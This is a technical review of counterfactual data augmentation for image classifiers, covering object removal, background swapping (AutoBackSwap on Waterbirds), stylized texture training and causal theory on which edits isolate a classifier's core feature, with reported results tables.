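*Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) is the fullest study of object removal as training data. They removed objects both to measure how much networks depend on surrounding objects and to reduce that dependence. They slightly widened human-annotated masks before an inpainter filled the holes. They removed only objects covering less than 30 percent of the image, because the inpainter worked poorly on larger ones.

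The first task was for a classifier to list the objects in COCO photographs, which cover 80 categories. The test compared the classifier's score for each object after removing that object with its scores after removing each of the others in turn. A keyboard classifier should score a keyboard without a monitor higher than a monitor without a keyboard, but in one photograph it gave 1.99 to the keyboard without monitors and 4.67 to the monitors without a keyboard. Across all classes, the image without the object scored higher than at least one image that still contained it in 34 percent of cases. For computer mice the figure was 95 percent, even though the classifier detected mice very well on ordinary test images.

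Shetty and colleagues then trained on edited images in two ways. One removed a random object and its label from each image. The other also penalised wrong orderings with the term

Σ_c max[ 0, S_c(I − c) − min_{j≠c} S_c(I − j) ]

where S_c(I − j) is the score for object c after the removal of object j from image I. The term is zero when every image that still contains c scores at least as high as the image without it.

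The table gives mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above those that don't (1 is perfect). "Unusual contexts" are natural photographs from a separate dataset, UnRel. The last column gives the share of wrong orderings.

| Training images | Edits | All COCO | Objects alone | Unusual contexts | Wrong orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (39,000) | None | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 34% |
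| All | Random removal | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 32% |
| All | Removal with penalty | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 25% |
| Two or more objects (30,000) | None | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 34% |
| Two or more objects | Random removal | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 31% |
| Two or more objects | Removal with penalty | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 27% |

Removal helped a little on natural photographs and did not reduce overall precision. With all the training data, the penalty reduced wrong orderings far more than random removal did, but random removal did better in unusual contexts. This is possibly because the same inpainter made the training and test edits, so a classifier could correct an ordering by learning that a keyboard-shaped patch of inpainting means "no keyboard". Nobody has tested this explanation, but it is a reason to give more weight to the results on natural photographs, which have no such patch.

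The second task was segmentation, which assigns a category to every pixel. On ADE20K, a collection of scenes with 140 categories, removing a car noticeably changed the segmentation of the road in 21 percent of images and of the sidewalk in 22 percent. Most other removals had little effect, which suggests that inpainting artefacts were not the main cause. Some dependence was reasonable, since a pot without its plant looks much like a bin, and the network often relabelled it as one.

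The results depended heavily on which objects the developer removed and how they treated the holes. The usual score is the overlap between predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area and averaged over categories. It was 0.377 without edits and fell to 0.320 when objects were removed at random, because some, such as beds and sofas, were too large to inpaint well. Favouring small objects raised it to 0.379. The best version, at 0.385, mostly removed objects that the network already segmented well, and penalised the network for still predicting the removed category in the hole.

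With that version, removals affected the road in at most 9 percent of images and the sidewalk in at most 14 percent. On real photographs without cars, the overlap score rose from 0.68 to 0.72 for roads and from 0.40 to 0.46 for sidewalks. On photographs with cars, the road score stayed at 0.86 and the sidewalk score fell from 0.67 to 0.65.

A smaller experiment with only cars, roads and sidewalks showed clearer harm from edits when the model trained on all the images, with the overall score falling from 0.774 to 0.742. When it trained only on images that contained at least two of the three categories, edits raised the overall score from 0.680 to 0.82, and the score on test images with a single category from 0.520 to 0.646. Oddly, the model trained with edits did better with less training data, and the scores have no error bars, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

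### An absent object and a misleading one

Removing monitors from training images teaches a classifier that a keyboard can appear without a monitor, but not how to classify images where an unexpected object appears in the monitor's place.

Suppose a classifier adds up evidence: 2 points for a keyboard, 0.5 for a monitor and −3 for a sink. It reports a keyboard when the total exceeds 1. A desk with a keyboard and a monitor scores 2.5. Without the monitor it scores 2, and without the keyboard 0.5, so the classifier is right each time. A kitchen with a sink scores −3, and removing the sink raises the score to 0, so the classifier is right both times. But a keyboard beside a sink scores −1, and the classifier misses it. If no kitchen in the training data contains a keyboard, removing objects can't produce an example that shows the −3 is wrong.

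Detecting this failure requires a conflict test. Shetty and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a few out-of-place objects disrupted object detectors. Their gain on UnRel suggests that training with objects removed also helps somewhat in unusual surroundings. But UnRel mixes many kinds of unusual images and does not separate those where an object's usual companion is missing from those where a companion object is misleading.

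### Adding, recolouring and recombining

Other edits can supply the missing combinations. For each edit, the table lists the invariance it rewards, with the keyboard as the example where possible, and a test that could expose its limit.

| Edit | What the model learns to ignore | A test of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the monitor with a flat patch | Whether a monitor or a patch is there | Break up the patch's outline; use a real desk with no monitor |
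| Inpaint over the monitor | Whether the monitor is present | Put the keyboard beside a sink |
| Add a monitor to a scene without a keyboard | The presence of a pasted monitor | Photograph a real monitor, with its shadow, in a similar scene |
| Recolour the cue | The colours used in training | Change the cue's texture but keep its average colour |
| Recombine shape, texture and background | The texture and background, if the label follows the shape | Add a second object beside the target |

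Adding objects also leaves traces. Wei and colleagues note that copy-and-paste images lack the shadows and reflections a real object would cause. A network might therefore learn to disregard only monitors without shadows.

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built images from separately controlled parts. One network generates a shape, another a texture and a third a background. The masking formula for background edits then combines them, with the generated texture in place of the photograph. Each part has its own class label, so the system can produce a red-wine shape with the texture of carbonara on a baseball background. ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow a billion combinations of labels. A classifier trained to predict the shape's class gets no useful information from the texture or background, because their classes are random.

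The clearest results come from handwritten digits whose colours or textures matched the label in training and were random at test time. Adding the recombined images raised test accuracy from 35.9 to 95.1 percent for coloured digits, and from 10.1 to 85.7 percent for digits with textures on both the digit and the background. Sauer and Geiger also ran a control that many augmentation studies lack, adding generated images in which the colour or texture still matched the digit. Accuracy then reached only 40.7 percent for colours and 10.4 percent for textures, so almost all of the benefit came from breaking the association rather than from having more images.

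On ImageNet, one network had three outputs, for shape, texture and background. On the standard shape-and-texture conflict images, the shape output had a shape bias of 55 percent, compared with 21 percent for an ordinary network. With the three outputs combined, ordinary accuracy was about two points lower (74.0 against 76.1 percent). On ImageNet-9, the gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand shrank from 7.3 to 3.3 points. Of that reduction, 2.8 points came from lower accuracy when the background matched and only 1.2 from higher accuracy when it was random. Invariance should reduce accuracy somewhat on matching backgrounds, but the gain on random ones was small.

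The method assumes one main object and a clear boundary between it and the background, which rules out many crowded scenes and medical images. Sauer and Geiger also found remnants of objects, such as a dog's snout, in some generated backgrounds. A new object usually covers the remnant, but a smaller one might not.

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, allow edits without a hand-built division into parts. Qraitem and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a prompt that named the class and the background, although this produces new images rather than edits of existing ones. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) instead generates changes that alter the classifier's prediction and uses feedback from a teacher to guide the correction. The method outperformed the alternatives on five datasets without advance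 knowledge of the spurious cue. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) also uses generated counterfactuals as training data.

A generator may change more than the developer intended. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes fast methods that change hair colour and gender together because the two are correlated. If hair colour is the label and gender is the spurious cue, an edit that changes both but keeps the old label would be a false accept. Changing hair colour and gender independently and checking all four combinations would reveal the problem.

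### Background edits compared with hiding part of the object

Most of these methods train a network to respond identically to an image and its edited copy. *CI-JEPA* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) instead trains it to predict how its response will change. It starts with a network that learns without labels by predicting its own internal representation of hidden image regions. It then adds a second task, which is to predict Z′ − Z, where Z is the representation of a photograph and Z′ is that of an edited copy.

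In photographs of 102 kinds of flower, one edit covered the flower's centre, another blurred the background, and a third tinted the background. Covering the centre changed the representation most, by 4.42 on average, compared with 3.48 for the tint and 2.83 for the blur. Dutta and colleagues take this ranking as a sign that the network responds more to the flower than to its surroundings.

The evidence for that is weak, as they largely acknowledge. They did not match the edits for area or strength and report no such distances for networks trained without the extra task, so the order may have nothing to do with their method. Accuracy on the validation set rose from 77.55 to 78.14 percent, a gain of six flowers out of 1,020.

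The training objective doesn't require invariance. A network can meet it even if its output changes strongly with a background tint, as long as the change is predictable. A fairer comparison would test the same patch over the flower's centre and over an equal area of background, in both the new and original networks.

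## Resampling: replacing a cue with one from another example

Resampling replaces a cue's value with one taken from another example. A photograph of a gull, for instance, keeps its label but gets the forest background from a photograph of a woodpecker, so the training set gains a combination that no original photograph shows. Erasing a cue can't add new combinations like this, since removing the monitor from a photograph of a keyboard doesn't put the keyboard beside a sink.

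### Which examples supply the new cue

The effect depends on where the new value comes from. The table shows how often each class would appear on water under different ways of choosing backgrounds, calculated from the group sizes in the Waterbirds training set.

| Source of the background | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|
| The original photograph | 5% | 95% |
| Another image of the same class | 5% | 95% |
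| Any training image | 26% | 26% |
| A random class, then an image from it | 50% | 50% |
| An image of the other class | 95% | 5% |

Replacing the background of a duck image with one from another duck image swaps one lake for another, so water predicts the class as well as before. Choosing the replacement without regard to class removes the correlation, even if the resulting backgrounds aren't evenly split between water and land. Always choosing it from the other class reverses the correlation.

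Xiao and colleagues tested the same distinction by training a separate network on each version of ImageNet-9. The table gives percent accuracy. The last column is for images that show scenery without the object, where guessing would score 11 percent.

| Training backgrounds | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
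| Same class | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random class | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next class | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |

Drawing replacement backgrounds from the same class did not reduce reliance on the background. The gap between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 23 points, slightly more than the 20 points after training on the originals. Drawing backgrounds from random classes closed the gap. The linear example predicted both results.

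The network trained on Mixed-Next learned a new shortcut, because a background that always comes from the next class still identifies the label. This network scored highest of the four on the Mixed-Next test, but it was right less than half the time when the background matched the object. A network can therefore score well on a conflict test by relying on the background if the test's mismatches follow the same pattern as those in training.

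### AutoBackSwap step by step

Roder and Schweighofer built a full training method, AutoBackSwap, around this kind of draw. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

1. A small network divides each photograph into a 16-by-16 grid and estimates which squares contain the bird. To train it, one annotator labelled 287 photographs in a little over four hours.
2. Two different thresholds turn these estimates into masks. A strict mask cuts out the bird with little scenery attached. A generous mask removes the bird from the scene, so that no part of it remains for the inpainter to complete.
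3. An inpainter called AOT-GAN fills the hole.
4. The program picks a class at random and then a filled background from that class.
5. It resizes, shifts and rotates the bird at random, pastes it onto the background and gives the result the bird's label.

The classifier trains only on these composites, with the ordinary loss. This corresponds to redrawing the cue in every example, the only edit that brought the cue's weight to zero in the linear case.

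Ideally, step 4 would pick a type of background at random, but that requires someone to label the backgrounds. The class is a good substitute when it strongly predicts the background, which is the situation the method is meant for. The choice of scheme made little difference. With no mismatched birds in training, worst-group accuracy was 92.2 percent when the program drew by background type or by class, and 91.7 percent when it drew from all backgrounds equally.

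### Training without counterexamples

Rebalancing also tries to weaken the link between cue and label, but it only changes how often the model sees existing examples or how much each one counts. Let P(y, s) be the share of training images with label y and cue s. The two approaches change it in different ways:

rebalancing: P(y, s) becomes proportional to w(y, s) · P(y, s)

drawing from the whole population: P(y, s) becomes P(y) · P(s)

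If no waterbird in the data stands on land, P(waterbird, land) is zero, and no weight w can change that. But the product P(waterbird) · P(land) is positive as long as the data contain some waterbirds and some images with land backgrounds.

Resampling also has an advantage over reweighting when counterexamples are rare rather than absent. Waterbirds contains 56 waterbirds on land, so weighting the four groups equally makes each of these images count about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Resampling can pair any of the 1,113 waterbirds with any of the 3,554 land scenes, which gives almost four million combinations.

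One successful form of rebalancing keeps a trained network's features and refits only its last layer, using data with equal numbers of examples from each group. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports 97 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when this approach is combined with a better choice of architecture and pretraining.

Refitting the last layer can work because a network often learns the core feature in ordinary training but gives it too little weight. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), a network trained with a matching background behind every bird had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4 percent on ordinary test images but 94 percent on images of the bird alone. Refitting can correct the weights only if some examples have a background that doesn't match the bird. If the background always matches,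 a last layer that relies on it fits the data as well as one that relies on the bird.

Roder and Schweighofer included last-layer retraining in the test mentioned earlier, in which they removed every mismatched bird from the training set. The table gives worst-group accuracy for a ResNet-50, averaged over five runs.

| Method | All training images | No mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
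| Heavy general augmentation | 74.3 | 15.9 |
| Group DRO (more weight on the worst group) | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| Last-layer retraining | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Chang and colleagues' method | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| AutoBackSwap | 93.0 | 92.2 |

Without counterexamples, last-layer retraining fell from second place to last. It did worse than ordinary training, possibly because the network could learn the background again during refitting. AutoBackSwap lost less than a point because it makes its own counterexamples, and it finished 13.1 points ahead of Chang and colleagues' method. Both methods used the same inpainter here, so inpainting quality does not explain the difference.

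Heavy augmentation blended pairs of images, pasted rectangles from one image into another and varied the colours. This added variety did not help, because none of the edits deliberately separated the bird from its scenery.

The Waterbirds result may be somewhat better than results elsewhere would be, for two reasons. First, Roder and Schweighofer chose each method's settings using the version of the task that included mismatched birds, partly by worst-group accuracy on validation images, so counterexamples influenced the settings even though they were absent from training. Second, the Waterbirds test images are cut-and-paste composites, so they resemble the images AutoBackSwap trains on.

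Results on computer-generated photographs, which have no pasted edges, suggest that most of the benefit does not depend on that resemblance. In a task with four types of vehicle, worst-group accuracy was 9.5 percent with ordinary training and 87.2 percent with AutoBackSwap. AutoBackSwap's large lead over Chang and colleagues' method did not carry over, since with exact masks the two scored 90.1 and 87.5 percent on the vehicles. On six versions of a task with four dog breeds, AutoBackSwap did better than that method on four and worse on two. All these tests rearrange kinds of background that also appear in training, so they do not measure how the classifiers would handle an unfamiliar kind of scene.

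### Why the filling mattered less here

Chang and colleagues found that accuracy on Waterbirds varied by as much as 14 points depending on how they filled the hole left by removing a bird. In AutoBackSwap, using an inpainter instead of simpler fillings raised worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points. Scrambled pixels, scrambled patches and the image's average colour came close to the inpainter, while plain grey and noise did worst.

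In Chang and colleagues' label-removing images, the filled region is the network's only sign that the bird is gone. AutoBackSwap fills the hole so that the background can go behind another bird, which may cover part of the filled region. The network learns from the mismatch between the new bird and the background in these images.

Resampling also makes a visible patch less harmful. A duck-shaped smudge stays with its background, which is as likely to be placed behind a woodpecker as behind another duck, so the smudge's shape is almost useless for predicting the new label.

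The masks mattered much more. Roder and Schweighofer compared three rules for labelling the squares that train the detector. The best rule counted a square as bird if the bird covered at least a quarter of it. Counting every square with at least one pixel of bird lowered worst-group accuracy only slightly. Counting only squares the bird filled lowered it sharply and also reduced overall accuracy.

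A tight mask can cut off the bill and feet, which can produce false accepts. It can also leave those parts in the background, where they may appear behind a bird of the other class. A loose mask copies a rim of the old background along with the bird, which is a milder fault. Very coarse grids (4 by 4 or 8 by 8 squares) also lowered worst-group accuracy substantially, regardless of how many images the annotator had labelled.

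### Resampling texture

Resampling can also be applied to cues that don't occupy a separate region of the image, such as texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, mostly keeps the shapes of objects, but their texture no longer indicates the class.

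The method, known as AdaIN, passes the photograph and the painting through a network and adjusts the photograph's internal feature maps. If f is one of these maps, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the painting's map has mean μₛ and standard deviation σₛ, then the new map is

f′ = σₛ · (f − μ)/σ + μₛ

A decoder turns the new maps back into an image. The formula moves the painting's overall statistics into the photograph but keeps the photograph's layout.

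A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet had a shape bias of 22 percent on the standard conflict images. Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised it to 81 percent, compared with 96 percent for human observers. Geirhos and colleagues made the training and test images with different style-transfer algorithms, so learning one algorithm's quirks could not explain the increase.

The change reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Training on both datasets together raised it to 74.6 percent, and further training on ordinary photographs raised it to 76.7 percent. That last step restores the link between texture and label, so Park and colleagues' results on fine-tuning are a good reason to measure shape bias again afterwards.

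Stylized training also made networks more robust to most kinds of image damage, though not to blur. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to greater use of shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested that explanation on 20 ImageNet classes in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained some networks on edge maps, which are black-and-white outlines without texture, and others on stylized versions of the photographs or outlines. All the networks also trained on ordinary photographs. In the table, the shape bias is calculated from the two columns before it, which count choices on 100 conflict images.

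| Added training images | Shape chosen | Texture chosen | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

Edge maps greatly increased the use of shape but made the network slightly less robust. The most robust network had the lowest shape bias of the four with added images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles and that the greater use of shape is a by-product. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) likewise treats a causal link between shape bias and robustness as unproven.

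The table also compares erasing texture with resampling it. The network still followed the texture on 15 of the 100 conflict images after training with edge maps, compared with 2 after training with stylized photographs. This favours resampling, but the comparison is uneven because Mummadi and colleagues gave the edge maps very little weight in the second half of training.

In another experiment, they took a network trained on ordinary photographs and used stylized images to adjust only the scale and shift parameters of its normalization layers. The network then classified 130 of 400 conflict images by shape, up from 63. As with the birds, it had already learned much of the useful feature but gave it too little weight.

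Mummadi and colleagues found that styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Changing style helps most when style is what differs between training and use. In *Rethinking Domain Generalization Baselines*, Cappio Borlino, D'Innocente and Tommasi (2021) borrowed styles from other images in the same training batch. They trained on three kinds of picture, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested on a fourth. Borrowing styles raised average accuracy from 78.5 to 84.3 percent, mostly because accuracy on sketches rose from 67.0 to 81.6. On a second dataset, with 65 classes of everyday objects, the gain was only 1.4 points.

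In *Style Augmentation*, Jackson, Atapour-Abarghouei and colleagues (2018) drew random style settings from a distribution fitted to paintings, rather than taking them from a source image. In one of their tests, a ResNet-50 trained on product and webcam pictures was tested on pictures of the same kinds of object from a better camera. Accuracy was 49 percent with no augmentation, 61 with random styles, 78 with traditional edits and 92 with both. Random styles therefore helped when added to traditional edits, but could not replace them.

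Jackson and colleagues note that style transfer randomises colour and contrast as well as texture. Colour or contrast may be part of the core feature. Burgert and colleagues found that models for medical images rely more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Randomising style in those tasks could produce many false accepts.

### What resampling costs

Training on cut-and-pasted images lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs. In the ImageNet-9 experiment, training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original images by 12.7 points. Most of that loss seems to come from the compositing itself, since the network trained on same-class backgrounds lost 10.9 points even though its backgrounds still predicted the label. Adding the original photographs to the training set would make the set look more natural but also bring back part of the spurious correlation.

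Some of the lost information may be useful, since a blurry shape far out at sea is probably not a woodpecker. Xiao and colleagues estimate that for about 35 percent of the ImageNet-9 test images, an ordinary network needs the background to classify the image correctly. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) placed objects from 918 ImageNet classes on plain or noisy backgrounds, and accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points in the six models they highlight.

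Random draws also create implausible scenes, such as a duck halfway up a bamboo stem. Roder and Schweighofer saw no drop in average accuracy, but they warn that unrealistic composites could cause unexpected failures in safety-critical uses.

A conflict test also tends to be harder when the background is further from the object's usual surroundings. Bersch and colleagues ranked backgrounds by how differently ten image classifiers represent the object's class and the background's original class. Across 35 models, accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most related ones. The decline remained after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams, so poor pasting does not explain it. However, some backgrounds, more often scenes with human-made surroundings, became easier as the mismatch grew. The same model can therefore score quite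 differently on two conflict tests that draw their backgrounds differently.

The most basic limit is that a cue on the object moves with it. If most of the waterbirds in a dataset wore leg rings, the composites would keep the rings. Roder and Schweighofer say their method does not address such cues.

Size is a less obvious example. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects against plain black, then tested it on scenes with the object covered by a rectangle. It was right about 23 percent of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing, apparently because the size of the rectangle indicated the size of the object. AutoBackSwap's random resizing should weaken that cue, but a developer has to think of each such cue and find a way to vary it.

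*Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) changes a training example's internal features instead of using masks. It shifts them towards the average features of other classes, with larger shifts towards classes that the network associates with that example. This can alter cues that nobody could cut out of the image. But the average features of a class of ducks represent ducks as well as water, so a shift meant to change the scenery may also change the animal.

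## Which edits are enough to isolate the core feature

Swapping backgrounds at random works well on Waterbirds because the background is the main cue there. Most datasets contain several cues, so a developer needs to know which set of edits would leave a model with only the core feature to use. Researchers in causal representation learning, a field that tries to recover the separate factors behind data such as images, have proved some answers. Put simply, the edits together must change everything except the core feature.

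### The conditions and the proof

One such result comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. In self-supervised learning, a network trains on unlabelled images by learning to represent two versions of the same image in similar ways. They call the factors that the edits leave alone the content, *c*, and the factors that the edits can change the style, *s*. If f is the process that turns these factors into pixels, the original and its edited copy are

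x = f(c, s) and x̃ = f(c, s̃)

The theorem rests on four main assumptions:

- The process f is smooth and invertible, so different factors always give different images.
- Every combination of content and style can occur in the data.
- The edits leave the content exactly as it was.
- Each style factor changes in at least some of the edits, and its new value can fall anywhere in a small range around the old one.

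Content may influence style, as when gulls mostly appear at sea. The network g then minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x̃)‖² − H(g(x))

The first term is a consistency penalty on the representations. The second favors high entropy H, which spreads the outputs evenly. Without the second term, the network could map every photograph to the same point. By the theorem, if g has exactly as many outputs as there are content factors, any smooth g that reaches the minimum has the form h(c), where h is invertible. The representation therefore contains all of the content and none of the style.

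The proof starts by showing that some function of the content alone reaches the minimum. Such a function gives both copies the same output, and a suitable rescaling spreads its outputs evenly. Any other function that reaches the minimum must therefore also give both copies the same output in practically every pair. Suppose that one output still depended on a style factor, such as the brightness of the water. Because everything is smooth, that output would steadily rise or fall over some small range of brightness. Under the assumptions, there is a positive probability that the original lies in the upper half of that range and the copy in the lower half. Their outputs would then differ, which contradicts the requirement that they match in practically every pair.

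The argument needs only small changes in style. The poor results for blur are compatible with this, because blur moves a background in one direction, towards haze, instead of spreading it over a range of nearby values. The Waterbirds dataset also fits the second assumption poorly, because it has few waterbirds on land and no gradual series of scenes between a lake and a bamboo forest.

*On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (2023) gives a related condition for labelled data, taken from Wang and colleagues (2022). A set of edits is a "causal essential set" if a finite chain of them can turn any input into any other input with the same core feature. Background swaps can turn a gull at sea into the same gull in a forest, but blurring cannot. Grey filling also fails the definition, because no edit turns a grey background back into a forest. It could still produce invariance,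 but only if the model treated each photograph exactly like its grey copy.

### Factors that the edits never vary

Content, as defined in the theorem, may include more than the core feature. If every waterbird photograph had a watermark and the edits replaced only the scenery, the theorem would guarantee that the representation kept the watermark along with the bird. A classifier trained on that representation could use either. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that the choice of edits implicitly determines what counts as content, and they urge particular care in fields such as medical imaging.

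A test of the theorem used artificial data with five content factors and five style factors, and measured how well each group could be predicted from the learned representation. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the representation did not help.

| Chance that each style factor changes | Factors correlated within each group | Content influences style | R² for content | R² for style |
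|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | No | No | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | Yes | No | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The style score in the last row may not be a failure. Content influences style there, so even a representation of pure content would partly predict style and score well on it. For example, knowing that a bird is a gull makes the sea a likely background. In the third row, the two groups are independent, so the 0.37 must come from style that remained in the representation. Because content alone can partly predict the background, a developer who can predict the background from a network's representation has not proved that the network uses it. Changing the background and observing the output is a better test.

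A second experiment used computer-rendered images of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot and a hare, under coloured lights. The table shows how well the representation predicted three of the factors after training with ordinary image edits. Random guessing would score 0.14 on the object's class.

| Edits | Object's class | Background colour | Spotlight position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
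| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour but nothing about the object. Cropping changes neither the background colour nor the object's class, so both should count as content and the network should have learned both. When the researchers instead changed chosen factors and rendered the scene again, the network learned the class every time. They suggest that ordinary edits break the assumptions by changing several factors together and adding variation that the renderer never produces.

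Combining both edits recovered the class, which the researchers describe as the only remaining content. However, the representation still predicted the spotlight's position almost perfectly, even though that position was independent of the class. The size of the representation also matters. In the artificial data, when a network had more outputs than there were content factors, the spare outputs encoded style because this raised the entropy. Nobody knows the right number of outputs for real photographs.

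### Choosing edits that stand in for an intervention

The theorem takes the edits as given. In *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2021) study how to choose them. Their training data come from several domains, such as countries or hospitals, and a hidden common cause links the domain to the label. For example, a photograph from Switzerland is more likely to show a cow than a camel, and more likely to show a pasture than a desert.

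Let h_d be the features that the domain causes, such as the colours of the landscape, and h_y the features that the label causes, such as the animal's shape. The direct way to break the link would be to move a cow into a desert and photograph it. An edit can replace that experiment if changing the finished photograph has the same effect as changing the landscape beforehand:

aug(f(h_d, h_y)) = f(do(h_d), h_y)

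Here do(h_d) means setting the domain's features from outside, for example at random, so that they no longer depend on the common cause. If the domains are handwritten digits at different angles, rotating each image by a random angle does this.

To choose among ten common transformations, including rotation, flips and changes of hue, Ilse and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. They split the images from the training domains into a training set and a validation set.
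2. For each transformation, they train a classifier to predict the domain from transformed images and record its accuracy on the validation set.
3. They select the transformation with the lowest average accuracy over five runs, along with any others within its standard error.

If a transformation makes the domain hard to recognise, it has probably disrupted the features that the domain causes. On the rotated digits, the domain classifier's accuracy was 65 percent with random rotation and at least 89 percent with every other transformation. Researchers can also use this accuracy to choose how strong an edit should be. In one test with three domains, accuracy was 93 percent with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and 52 percent with rotations through the full circle.

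The next table gives percent accuracy on a domain absent from training. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the model is tested on whichever style was left out.

| Dataset | No edits | Selected edits | All ten edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 85.7 | 95.9 | 70.5 |
| Digits with misleading colours | 17.1 | 74.1 | 65.4 |
| PACS | 67.1 | 74.9 | 58.8 |

Using every available edit was worse than using none on two of the three datasets, so variety doesn't make up for poorly chosen edits. However, imperfect edits still helped in a simulation with five domain features and five label features, where adding noise to at least three of the domain features reduced the error even when some label features also received noise.

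The selected edits worked well, but on two datasets the selection was fragile because the transformations barely differed in domain-classifier accuracy. The two training domains of coloured digits differed only in how often the colour matched the digit, so even the best possible domain classifier would be right only 52.5 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy was between 50.0 and 50.4 percent for all ten transformations, and the procedure chose hue and sideways shifts by a few thousandths of a point. On PACS, its accuracy was between 96 and 97 percent for all ten. Rotation missed selection by 0.13 points, although the researchers report that random rotation alone drastically lowers task accuracy there.

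The procedure can also select edits that damage the core feature. An edit that blanked the whole image would get the best score because it would hide the domain completely. The researchers limit the strength of each transformation to prevent this, but they acknowledge that there is usually no way to check that an edit leaves h_y intact. Because domain and label are correlated, a domain classifier can partly rely on the animal, so an edit may score well just by obscuring the animal.

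### What a few pairs can remove from a linear model

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, ask how many edited pairs a model needs. Their method, noisy counterfactual matching, applies to a linear model with weights θ. If two inputs differ only in a spurious cue, with difference δ = x − x′, the model should give them the same output, which requires

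θ · δ = 0

Suppose the inputs have three features (shape, background, watermark) with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. A pair that differs only in background, by (0, 1, 0), forces w₂ to be zero but doesn't constrain w₃. A pair that changes both background and watermark, by (0, 1, 1), requires only that w₂ + w₃ = 0, so the model can still use the contrast between them. Removing both features takes two pairs whose differences aren't multiples of each other. In general, a set of pairs forces the model to be invariant to every linear combination of their differences (their span), but not to any other change.

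Suppose that a careless background swap also alters the bird slightly, so that the difference is (0.1, 1, 0). The constraint becomes 0.1w₁ + w₂ = 0, or w₂ = −0.1w₁. A model that uses shape must then give the background a small weight of the opposite sign. If a second careless swap gives the difference (−0.1, 1, 0), both constraints hold only when w₁ and w₂ are zero, so the model can no longer use shape either.

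Bai and colleagues avoid this by enforcing invariance only to the main directions of change. They put the differences into a matrix and apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the differences are largest. They then project the top r directions out of every input and train the model as usual. For the two careless pairs, the background direction has a singular value of 1.41 and the shape direction 0.14, so projecting out only the first removes the background and keeps the shape.

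For logistic regression, they prove that

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖θ‖ · (2√λ₁ · ‖ε‖ / (σₛ − σₛ₊₁) + √λₛ₊₁)

Here ‖ε‖ is the size of the errors in the pairs, and λ₁ measures the largest change in the cues between training and test. The σ terms are singular values of the error-free differences, and s is the smaller of r and the number of spurious directions. The last term measures the cues left in the model when r is too small. The bound assumes that the error-free pairs span all the spurious directions and that the errors are small compared with the gap σₛ − σₛ₊₁. With enough perfect pairs, the extra loss is zero.

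The number of pairs can be small. In a simulation with 100 dimensions, 20 of them spurious, 20 perfect pairs were enough to match a model trained directly on the test distribution. An experiment on coloured digits used a linear classifier trained on features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and captions. With 256 pairs, accuracy under reversed colours rose from 9.3 to 69.3 percent, and the best possible score was 75 percent. Performance was already stable at 128 pairs, but 32 were too few.

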